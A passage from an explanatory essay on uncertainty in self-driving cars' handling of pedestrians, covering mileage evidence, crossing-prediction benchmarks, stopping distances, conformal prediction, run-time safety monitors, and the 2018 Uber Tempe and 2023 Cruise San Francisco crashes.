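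Wrong labels for the conditions also distort the estimates. In the hypothetical example, suppose someone mislabels 2% of the clear-day cases as rainy nights, adding 20 pedestrians, one of whom the detector missed. The uncertainty for rainy nights falls from 0.2 to 0.07 and the expected miss rate from 10% to 6.7%, although nobody has observed another pedestrian on a rainy night. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into other situations, the estimates for those situations also became too optimistic. In fog, where there was little other evidence to dilute the error, moving even a few results had a visible effect. However, they report that the uncertainty rose as they moved more results, whereas it falls in the hypothetical example. They also propose dividing an observation between situations when the conditions are uncertain. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining,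 a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

Old evidence also loses value as the road and the car change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point, from a mailing list for safety engineers, that mileage arguments assume the system and its pattern of use don't change. *CUBICS* gives old and new observations equal weight and warns that this may make its estimates overconfident if performance drifts.

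Software updates make the problem worse, because developers change the network to improve it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that this is common in safety research, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the miles by release would leave too little data for each. Combining them is a reasonable way to measure how the service has performed so far. The combined miles are less convincing as evidence about the next release, and Waymo itself relies on a separate safety assessment before each one.

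Starting the record again would greatly increase the uncertainty. Between the March and June data updates, Waymo added 50.7 million miles and one crash that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 12 expected for human drivers. With that quarter's data alone, the 95% interval for the reduction in such crashes would start at about 54%, compared with 84% for the whole record. Even if the cars caused no deaths in the quarter, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. At the same pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version of the software.

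As a compromise, engineers can give old miles less weight than new ones. If they give half weight to everything before the latest quarter, Waymo's 271 million miles count as about 161 million. The right weight depends on what changed in the software. A new route-planning feature may have no effect on pedestrian detection, while retraining the network could introduce a weakness that no earlier miles could have revealed. Rerunning old recordings through the new software can expose some of these weaknesses before release, but cannot show how people would have reacted if the car had moved differently.

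## Whether pedestrian behaviour is irreducibly random

A car's predictions of what a pedestrian will do remain uncertain however many pedestrians developers record. Researchers usually call this uncertainty aleatoric, but they disagree about whether it is irreducible.

The survey *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (2022) takes the strict view that even complete knowledge could not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Another survey, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), gives the example of a pedestrian who may use a crosswalk or carry on along the pavement. A good argument for the strict view is that people at a kerb may not have decided yet whether to cross, in which case there is no decision for a camera to record.

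Others hold that "irreducible" only ever means irreducible given the car's inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* illustrates this with two classes of data points that overlap when described by one feature but separate completely when a second is added. For a car, the second feature might be a person's gaze or posture, a ball in the road, or a view past a parked van. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) counts uncertainty about where a pedestrian intends to go as aleatoric, although the pedestrian usually knows where they intend to go. Czarnecki and Salay point out that distance and occlusion limit how much information about a pedestrian reaches the sensors, so some of what looks random in the car's data may be obvious to a bystander.

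BMW's engineers call a pedestrian's unpredictable appearance in the lane aleatoric. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis, treats uncertainty about a pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle as epistemic, because somebody either is or isn't there. Both labels can be right, because a camera on the far side of a parked van could establish whether someone is standing there now, but not whether they will step out in two seconds.

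### What an extra clue is worth

Suppose 30 of 100 people at a kerb step out. If a car has no other information, its uncertainty about whether each person will step out is 0.88 bits of entropy. Suppose it can also detect which way they are facing, and that 26 of the 40 people facing the road step out, but only 4 of the other 60 do. The average uncertainty then falls to 0.59 bits, so a third of the uncertainty that seemed irreducible came from missing information about which way people were facing.

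But for the people facing the road, the uncertainty rises to 0.93 bits because their chance of stepping out is now 65%, closer to even odds. *JUCAL* states more generally that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but can increase it for particular subgroups.

A ball in the road is an extreme case of better information making a car less certain about what will happen. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in 10,000 passes, and a ball rolls out first in a tenth of those cases. Suppose also that a ball rolls out with no child behind it once in 100,000 passes. When a ball appears, the chance of a child rises from 0.01% to 50%.

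Extra features also tend to increase epistemic uncertainty, because fewer recordings share any given combination of them.

### Several paths instead of one

A network that predicts a single path handles an undecided pedestrian badly. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of staying at the kerb and a 40% chance of being 3 metres into the road two seconds later. If training penalises the squared error, the average penalty for predicting a position *y* metres into the road is

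0.6 × *y*² + 0.4 × (*y* − 3)²

The expected squared error is lowest at *y* = 1.2, so the network learns to predict that the person will be 1.2 metres into the road, which never happens. If the car will pass between 2 and 4 metres from the kerb, this prediction also makes its path look clear, although there is a 40% chance that someone will be in it. *Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2021) and *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) both describe this averaging problem. Penalising the absolute error instead gives the median, which is 0 metres here. The person may actually stay at the kerb, but this prediction leaves out the possibility that they step into the car's path.

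The usual solution is to predict several paths and give each a probability. *Robots That Can See* (2023) does this with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

*P*(position at time *t*) = sum over paths *m* of *w*ₘ × *N*(μₘ(*t*), σₘ(*t*))

Each path *m* has a weight *w*ₘ, an expected position μₘ(*t*) and a spread σₘ(*t*) that describes how far the person may be from that position. In the kerb example, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

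Networks do not always use all the paths available to them. In a test with three pedestrians in a Y-shaped corridor, *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) allowed a network six types of path, but only two stayed in use unless training included special safeguards, which kept all six in use. *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (2024) also encourages variety, by correcting only the predicted path closest to what happened, so that training doesn't pull the others towards it.

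Scoring several predicted paths is also difficult. Researchers often generate a set of paths, such as 20, and count only the error of the one closest to the path the pedestrian actually took. A planner cannot do this, because the closest path can't be identified in advance. A network could also score well by scattering its paths in all directions. *MMCM* (2025), a study of human motion prediction, finds that two common scores give too little weight to rare outcomes and do not account for inaccurate predictions.

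*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) lists alternatives that score the whole distribution, such as the logarithmic penalty also used to train classifiers. If a person steps out, this penalty is 0.9 for a network that gave stepping out a 40% chance and 4.6 for one that gave it 1%.

### Predicting who will cross

Most experiments on crossing use two sets of videos filmed from cars, JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 clips from North America and Europe. PIE has almost ten times as many frames, but *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes that they were all filmed in Toronto in clear weather. In the standard test, a model is given about half a second of video of a pedestrian and predicts whether they will start to cross one to two seconds later.

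*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. Its model combines the pedestrian's past and predicted path, the car's speed, the images, and the positions of nearby road users, the road and the pavement. It is right 93% of the time on PIE and 89% on the full JAAD set. These percentages overstate how well the model predicts crossing, because most people in the videos don't cross. The published scores imply that about 27% cross in the PIE test and 18% in the JAAD test, which gives roughly the following results per 1,000 cases.

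| Test | People who cross | Crossings predicted | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 270 | 238 | 32 | 39 |
| JAAD (full set) | 180 | 148 | 32 | 80 |

The model therefore misses 12% of the crossings on PIE and 18% on JAAD. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports slightly higher accuracy on JAAD (91%), with fewer false alarms but more misses (22%).

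Progress on PIE has slowed. In Landry and Akhloufi's comparison, the best accuracy rose from 86% in 2020 to 92% in 2022 and 93% in 2023, and it is still 93%. A model from 2020 already found 89% of the crossings, about as many as TrajFusionNet+, though 31% of its warnings were false, compared with 14% now. Irreducible randomness could produce such a plateau, but so could missing inputs, labelling errors or too little training data.

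Experiments that add or remove inputs are more informative. Li and Wang (2026), in *STC-MGNet*, tested a model with different combinations of pose (the positions of 19 points on the body), images of the pedestrian's surroundings, and the car's speed. The table gives the model's accuracy on three tests, one of which is a subset of JAAD consisting mainly of people who are crossing or about to cross. The last row, calculated from the published scores, gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer.

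| Inputs | JAAD subset | JAAD (full set) | PIE | Share of PIE crossings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 62% | 82% | 82% | 47% |
| Pose and images | 67% | 83% | 83% | 48% |
| Pose and speed | 64% | 83% | 85% | 57% |
| All three | 70% | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Same answer for everyone | 63% | 82% | 73% | 0% |

On both JAAD tests, predicting from pose alone was no more accurate than making the same prediction for every pedestrian. On PIE, adding images and speed reduced the share of missed crossings from 53% to 23%, so more than half of the original misses were not due to irreducible randomness. On the full JAAD set, however, the extra inputs greatly reduced false alarms but did not help the model detect more crossings.

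Location alone is also a poor predictor of crossing. When *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) removed every input except the pedestrian's location, performance fell by 14 percentage points on the JAAD subset, 21 on the full set and 15 on PIE. None of these experiments isolates gaze, which a network can infer only indirectly from the head or the image.

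The car's speed may be less useful for predicting crossings in a driverless car than it was for Landry and Akhloufi's model, which found 88% of the crossings on PIE with it and 76% without it. Pedestrians do respond to speed, but the cars in the videos had human drivers, who may have slowed down because someone looked ready to cross. The model could then be learning partly from the driver's judgement, which would be missing in a driverless car.

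### What error remains elsewhere

Models also do worse outside the conditions in which researchers usually test them. When Landry and Akhloufi trained one model on both datasets, without the car's speed, it found 74% of the crossings on PIE and 62% on JAAD. The missing speed explains nearly all of the drop on PIE. It cannot explain the drop on JAAD, where removing the speed did not reduce the share of crossings found in the separate test. Landry and Akhloufi suspect that such models fit one dataset too closely.

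In *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) tested eight older models on a new dataset of more than 5,000 pedestrians in dense South Asian traffic. They measured how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses than to a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Guessing would get 50%. The best model got 86% on the earlier PIE dataset but only 71% on the new data. Many of the streets have no signals or crosswalks, and drivers rarely yield, so people hesitate, pause or turn back even after starting to cross. The new videos also include night scenes and more hidden pedestrians, so the lower scores don't prove that these pedestrians behave more randomly.

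Predicting a person's exact path is a different task. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) used drone recordings of one German junction to predict pedestrians' positions up to 2.4 seconds ahead. The average error at the end of the path was 0.55 metres. Penalising large errors more heavily during training reduced it to 0.50 metres, and adding the time to a possible collision and the location of crossing areas reduced it to 0.49 metres.

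Together, the two changes cut the number of final errors above 1 metre by about a quarter, a bigger improvement than in the average error. These large errors matter most for safety, because a metre can be the difference between standing on the kerb and standing in front of the car. But a drone has a much better view than a car does, and Avineri and colleagues say the method needs testing at other sites.

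None of these results shows how much of the remaining error is irreducible. To find out, researchers would need many cases in which everything a car could measure was the same but people behaved differently, and no two real scenes are that similar. The experiments do show that better inputs remove some of the supposed randomness, so today's error rate is not a natural limit.

### Pedestrians react to the car

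A pedestrian's decision also depends on what the car does. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that PIE distinguishes between intending to cross and crossing. Someone may want to cross but wait because a car is approaching too fast. The chance that they step out changes if the car slows down, so it is not a fixed property of the person.

Pedestrian behaviour may also change if the car has no driver. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of automated truck platoons, summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones, and considered it less risky. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross, but higher speeds and shorter gaps made people more likely to wait. People may behave differently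 in traffic than they report in questionnaires.

The effect could also go the other way. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians first judge a vehicle by its speed, distance and the gaps in traffic, then look for confirmation, for instance from the driver. Without a driver, they lose that source of confirmation, and some may hesitate. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis on Public Roads*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied 33 participants in an area where a commercial robotaxi service operates.

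Recordings from human-driven cars may therefore give the wrong probabilities for how pedestrians behave around driverless ones. This error is epistemic, since developers can reduce it by recording pedestrians around driverless cars. But they may have to keep recording, because people can learn how the cars behave and software updates can change that behaviour.

### Twelve metres

A car can also protect people whose behaviour it predicts wrongly. Suppose a person appears 12 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If *v* is its speed in metres per second, its stopping distance is

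0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 7)

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total needed | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m | 0 |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 8.8 m | 14.4 m | 21 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m | 40 km/h |

From 30 km/h, the car stops with almost 3 metres to spare. From 50 km/h, it travels more than half of the 12 metres before braking and hits the person at about 40 km/h. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 36 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the car would hit the person at about 9 km/h even if it had been travelling at 30 km/h.

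Prediction can help a great deal if the person was visible earlier. At 50 km/h, a correct warning one second sooner would give the car another 13.9 metres, enough to stop. But the car travels 2.7 metres in the about 0.2 seconds that Landry and Akhloufi's model needs per prediction on a consumer graphics card, excluding the time to detect and track the pedestrian. If the person was hidden behind a van, the car had no pose or gaze to analyse.

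A speed limit near occlusions deals with this case. The car measures the distance *d* to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter its path, and drives slowly enough to stop within it. With the same reaction time and braking, the highest speed is

*v* = −3.5 + √(12.25 + 14*d*)

This gives about 49 km/h for a distance of 20 metres, 36 km/h for 12 metres and 20 km/h for 5 metres. The calculation doesn't require the probability that someone is behind the van.

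### Reachable sets and responsibility

A reachable set contains every position that a person could reach within a given time. If people can run at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, the set is a disc with a radius of 3 metres after one second and 6 metres after two. A planner can then look for a path on which the car is never anywhere that a person could be at the same moment. This protects everyone who stays within the assumed limits, whatever they decide to do.

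However, the sets grow quickly. If a car travelling at 50 km/h is just too close to a point to stop before it, the car will reach that point in about 1.5 seconds. A person running at 3 metres per second can cover 4.5 metres in that time, so anyone within 4.5 metres of the car's path could get in front of it. At 30 km/h, the distance is 3.3 metres. It never falls below 1.5 metres, because the person can run that far while the car is still reacting.

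A car that tried to rule out every possible collision with a pedestrian could hardly drive past a busy pavement. Engineers therefore have to assume more about people, for example that they need time to turn round or will not climb over a railing. These assumptions reduce the set of movements the car must allow for, which makes normal driving possible but protects fewer people, because some may move in ways the assumptions exclude.

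Responsibility-sensitive safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, makes such assumptions explicit. It sets minimum distances based on what road users can reasonably expect of one another. For a person standing in the lane ahead, the minimum distance is

*v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*)

Here ρ is the response time, *a* is the car's maximum acceleration during that time, and *b* is its minimum braking deceleration. With the earlier values and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the stopping distance from 50 km/h is 23 metres instead of 20.7, because the car may still be speeding up when the person appears.

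The same approach can cover people the car cannot see. A rule might assume that hidden pedestrians move no faster than 2 metres per second. If the car follows the rule and someone sprints out at 5 metres per second, the car is not to blame under this scheme, but the person may still be badly hurt. The limit therefore determines which pedestrians the rule protects, and a low limit will often exclude children chasing balls.

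### A region with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region around a predicted position. Suppose engineers have 99 earlier predictions of where a pedestrian would be in two seconds, and they measure how far each was from the person's true position. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, say 1.3 metres. For the next pedestrian, they draw a circle of radius 1.3 metres around the predicted position. The person will be inside it with a probability of at least 95%.

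The new error and the 99 old ones make 100 errors in total. If their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, with *n* past errors and a tolerated failure rate α, engineers take the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The network doesn't have to be accurate or estimate its own uncertainty, because a poor predictor gets a larger circle.

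A stricter guarantee takes more data. For 99.9%, engineers need at least 999 past errors, and with exactly 999 they have to use the largest one. To make the guarantee cover a whole path, they can use the largest error along each past path instead of the error at one moment.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the past and new cases could have come in any order. This assumption fails if the engineers collected the old errors in summer and the car now drives in snow. It can also fail if the car slows down whenever the circle touches its lane, because people who learn this may step out more often than they did in the old recordings.

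Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose 94% of them stay on the pavement and the circle contains 98% of these, while the other 6% step out and the circle contains only 48% of them. The overall figure is still 95%, but the circle misses more than half of the pedestrians who matter most, those who step out. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they can recognise in advance, such as people facing the road, but people about to step out are not such a group because engineers don't yet know who they are.

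### The cost of caution

Assuming more dangerous behaviour can make each of these measures safer, but it also slows the car. On a 200-metre street where parked cars limit the clear distance to 5 metres, the speed limit near occlusions would be 20 km/h, and the drive would take 36 seconds instead of 14 at 50 km/h. The JAAD results suggest that if the car also braked for everyone Landry and Akhloufi's model predicted would cross, it would stop needlessly about 80 times for every 148 people who were really going to cross. Hard braking for no visible reason can also cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

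*Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024), a survey-based study, raises the possibility that cautious driverless cars would encourage jaywalking and disrupt traffic, because people would expect the cars to slow for them. It recommends proven street designs as part of the solution.

Waymo has made its cars more assertive, which the company says makes them more predictable. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that an engineering professor saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had cleared the crossing. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the cars will now also cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. This keeps traffic moving, but the truck can hide a pedestrian.

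*Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024) presents a planning method that can lower the car's top speed and leave more room around obstacles, depending on the uncertainty. Zhang reports that the method improved safety in simulations with unexpected behaviour, such as a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back.

Probabilities are still useful for deciding when to brake. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and braking would prevent it, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.1%. Most crossing experiments test whether a model can separate likely crossers from unlikely ones, not whether its probabilities are well calibrated. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of someone stepping out is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters that the model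 rated as very safe, with nobody stepping out in any of them.

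## Whether each kind needs its own safety measures

Gansch and Adee separate three kinds of uncertainty because they think each calls for different measures. According to Fauriat, analysts usually represent aleatoric uncertainty with a probability distribution and calculate its effect on the result, and they reduce epistemic uncertainty by gathering information or improving the model. Neither step deals with the third kind, ontological uncertainty, which can arise when an object is missing from the model.

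### Four means and three kinds

Gansch and Adee divide the ways of handling uncertainty into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. They adapt this scheme from one that Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues developed for faults in computer systems. Prevention keeps uncertainty out, for example through a simpler design or a narrower ODD. Removal finds and reduces it, either by analysis during development or by field observation and updates after release. Tolerance keeps the car safe while the uncertainty remains, for example with overlapping sensors. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left, so that the manufacturer can decide whether to release the car.

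Gansch and Adee do not pair every means with every kind. The table does, with one illustrative measure in each cell.

| Means | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Slow down beside parked cars that could hide someone | Keep the car out of fog until it has passed enough tests in fog | Use only roads with barriers that keep most people and objects out |
| Removal | Add a roadside camera that covers the space behind a parked van | Record more wheelchair users at night and retrain the detector | Review every emergency stop by customers' cars for missing scenarios |
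| Tolerance | Choose a path that is safe whether or not the person steps out | Slow down when the networks in an ensemble disagree | Brake for any solid object in the lane, whatever its class |
| Forecasting | Estimate how often people at the kerb step out | Calculate a confidence interval for the miss rate | Estimate how often new kinds of object will appear |

The kind of uncertainty matters most for removal and forecasting. Engineers will not learn about fallen sofas from recordings of wheelchair users at night, and a confidence interval for the miss rate does not cover objects missing from the test. Prevention and tolerance depend less on the kind of uncertainty. Braking for any solid object also protects a wheelchair user whom the detector fails to recognise, and slowing down beside parked cars helps protect whatever comes out from between them.

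### Tolerating what nobody foresaw

Gansch and Adee recommend prevention first. They accept that prevention and removal are not enough on an open road, so the car also needs tolerance "to cope with unforeseen scenarios". But they argue that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because developers can build only limited knowledge into a car. They prefer removal during use, through field observation.

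These two statements are hard to reconcile, because unforeseen scenarios are where ontological uncertainty causes harm. Field observation also helps only after a car has encountered such a scenario, so something else has to protect the people present the first time.

Class-free braking is the best counterexample to the claim about tolerance, because a car can stop for a sofa without being able to recognize sofas. Its developers still had to foresee that something solid might lie in the road, but they could use one broad description instead of a long list of objects. The claim still holds for hazards outside that description, such as ice.

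The benefit of diverse sensors depends on how the car combines their results. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor checks the area immediately relevant to safety, and a majority of independent perception paths must confirm each object there before the system passes it on. Suppose three paths have independent errors, and each misses 10% of familiar pedestrians and 70% of unfamiliar objects (the figure in Gansch and Adee's example).

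| Rule for accepting an object | Familiar pedestrians missed | Unfamiliar objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One path alone | 10% | 70% |
| At least two of three paths | 2.8% | 78% |
| Any one of three paths | 0.1% | 34% |

Majority voting improves detection when each path usually detects the object, but worsens it when each path usually misses. It therefore helps with familiar pedestrians but discards some unfamiliar objects that only one path detects. Accepting a detection from any path keeps these objects but increases false alarms. If each of three paths independently reports a ghost object in 1% of frames, the car would react to one in about 3% of frames, compared with 0.03% under majority voting. *Connected Dependability Cage* also raises a safety flag when the paths differ by more than a set tolerance, which may preserve some of the warnings that a vote would discard.

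Real paths are also less independent than these figures assume. If developers trained all three on the same list of classes, the paths may all miss the same object and classify the lane as empty. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to predict when a detector has missed a person. Its knowledge comes from outside the detector, so it can reveal failures even when the detector's own signals look normal.

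### Monitors that watch the car as it drives

A run-time monitor checks the driving system during operation and warns or intervenes when it finds a problem. Miao, Darir and Mitra built one for a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane (*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, 2026). A Bayesian neural network takes each output of the perception system and estimates a set of states the car might really be in. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these. If the perception system puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres but the set includes gaps as short as 22 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 22 metres.

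Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road shape, weather and steering method. All 54 were safe when the simulator supplied perfect perception, but 45 led to a collision or a lane departure when the car relied on its neural networks. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. Its success varied widely by steering method. It made all 15 unsafe cases safe with one method, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

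In the other 12 cases, the car's true state was at some point missing from the set. This is a small version of the ontological problem, because acting on the worst possibility in a set does not protect against a possibility outside it. The experiment did not test unfamiliar objects, though. Experts chose the important conditions, mainly rain and fog, in advance, and there were no pedestrians.

Other monitors predict collisions instead of correcting perception. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) note that rules cover only the hazards somebody specified, while a learned monitor depends on its training data. They therefore search for simulated scenarios that the monitor gets wrong and retrain it on those. On Baidu's Apollo driving software, their monitor found up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than existing monitors did, with a median warning time of 2.8 to 4.2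 seconds. The search also improved the monitor's score on previously missed dangers by up to 13.2 points over other ways of choosing scenarios. But the monitor was run at a false positive rate of 5%. At 10 frames per second, it would wrongly flag about 1,800 frames in an hour of safe driving, so the car could not brake for every flag.

Combining two different warnings still leaves gaps. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a monitor for navigation, not perception, on 2,000 new scenarios, using criteria fixed in advance. One warning used the distance to an obstacle, and the other used a "stress" signal from the planner, which could be far higher when no escape routes remained. Braking could have prevented 309 of the collisions.

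| Which warning came in time | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 128 |
| Stress only | 85 |
| Distance only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

The stress signal alone gave timely warning of 69% of these collisions, and the distance alone gave timely warning of 47%. Together they gave timely warning of 75%, which left a quarter without any.

Monitoring a network's own uncertainty can fail in safety-critical situations. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter in which animals crossed the road and an uncertainty monitor never reacted. In another, the monitor reacted to a pedestrian in the lane, but not for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger an intervention, and the car hit the pedestrian. The paper's own system stopped in both encounters. These are selected illustrations, so they show how such a monitor can fail but not how often it does.

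A correct warning also has to change what the car does. In the encounter with the animals, a check based on responsibility-sensitive safety requested braking, but the driving system chose a higher-scoring plan. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a similar gap between perceiving a hazard and braking for it, in driving models that also reason in language. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of simulated hazard scenes at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. Letting the model replan as it approached a stationary vehicle made the problem worse.

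The evidence, nearly all of it from simulation, therefore contradicts the strong version of Gansch and Adee's claim but supports a weaker one. A car can tolerate some things its developers never thought of, provided it responds to a broad property such as solidity or a shrinking gap. Monitors that rely on a network's uncertainty or on listed conditions are much less dependable for such things.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

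Suppose developers find that 30 of 100 people waiting at a certain type of kerb step out. They attribute the uncertainty to a shortage of data and record 9,900 more people. The 95% interval for the share who step out narrows from roughly 22–40% to 29–31%, but the car still cannot predict who will step out. Slowing down would have taken less effort, as would checking whether another clue, such as the direction people are facing, distinguishes those who step out from those who don't.

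An ensemble does not reliably correct errors caused by a class that all its members lack. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians. Six of these misses are errors that vary from network to network, and four involve costumes absent from the training images. Combining five networks might recover most of the six, but even fifty would not reliably recover the other four. Gansch and Adee's method could help here, because engineers can add a shared cause to its Bayesian network and see which supposedly separate parts depend on it.

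Engineers can also mistake missing knowledge for randomness. If a detector often misses wheelchair users at night, engineers may blame the darkness and buy a better camera. The camera will help somewhat, but the detector will still have been trained on very few examples of wheelchair users.

These mistakes waste money and time, but they need not hurt anyone if another measure protects the pedestrian in the meantime. They are much more dangerous when engineers use the diagnosis to justify leaving out a protective measure. For example, a team that considers a danger "only" epistemic might postpone a lower speed limit because it expects retraining to solve the problem.

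### Slower cars and smaller domains

A lower speed helps against all three kinds. A car that can stop within the distance it can see will stop for a child who runs out, a wheelchair user it recognises late, or a sofa lying in the road. If it does hit someone, it hits them with less energy, since a car at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. But a lower speed will not prevent a collision with something the car never detects, and a slow car can be a hazard on a fast road.

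A narrower ODD also reduces all three kinds of uncertainty. BMW's traffic-jam system rarely encounters pedestrians, so their decisions matter less. Its engineers can cover more of the remaining conditions with data, and fewer strange objects turn up on a motorway than in a city.

A ban on driving in heavy rain covers only heavy rain, while a ban on driving on certain streets at certain hours covers everything that could happen there, including things nobody has imagined. Blad (2026) reports a request for the second type of restriction in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. School districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were travelling to and from school, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

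Restrictions based on weather or light also require the car to recognise when it is leaving its domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for automated parking that produces a confidence score as the car drives. The score combines current conditions, such as fog and lighting, with the network's uncertainty and the quality of its training and testing. The paper demonstrates the monitor in simulation but does not report whether it prevents collisions.

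They also learn the limits of the domain from simulated drives, but an engineer would have to check and correct the resulting rules before a car could rely on them. For some light conditions, one rule excludes every speed above 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain, the rules allow visibility below about 2.6 km but exclude better visibility.

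### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

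| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
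| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the best evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the collision point and needed only about 29 metres to stop at the system's maximum braking.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Even after the delay, the system did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at the system's maximum throughout the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced this to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and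 with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving.

All three kinds of uncertainty could describe this crash. Whether someone would cross there that evening was effectively random to the system, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The changing classifications suggest epistemic uncertainty, because the system seems to have learned too little about people pushing bicycles. The uncertainty could also be called ontological, because NTSB found that the design did not provide for pedestrians who cross away from crossings. According to the same report, however, the system could predict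 such a path for someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

Uber's engineers surely knew that people cross between junctions, so the software's failure to account for this was probably not a case of ontological uncertainty under Gansch and Adee's broad definition of the model. It looks like one only if "the model" means the software.

The system had a category for unknown objects, "other", but it treated all such objects as stationary and ignored those not directly in the car's path. An unknown state in the software is useful only if it leads to a cautious response.

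After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber also allowed maximum braking to make a crash less severe and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. None of these changes depends on which kind of uncertainty caused the crash.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by General Motors' then subsidiary Cruise. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It also concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

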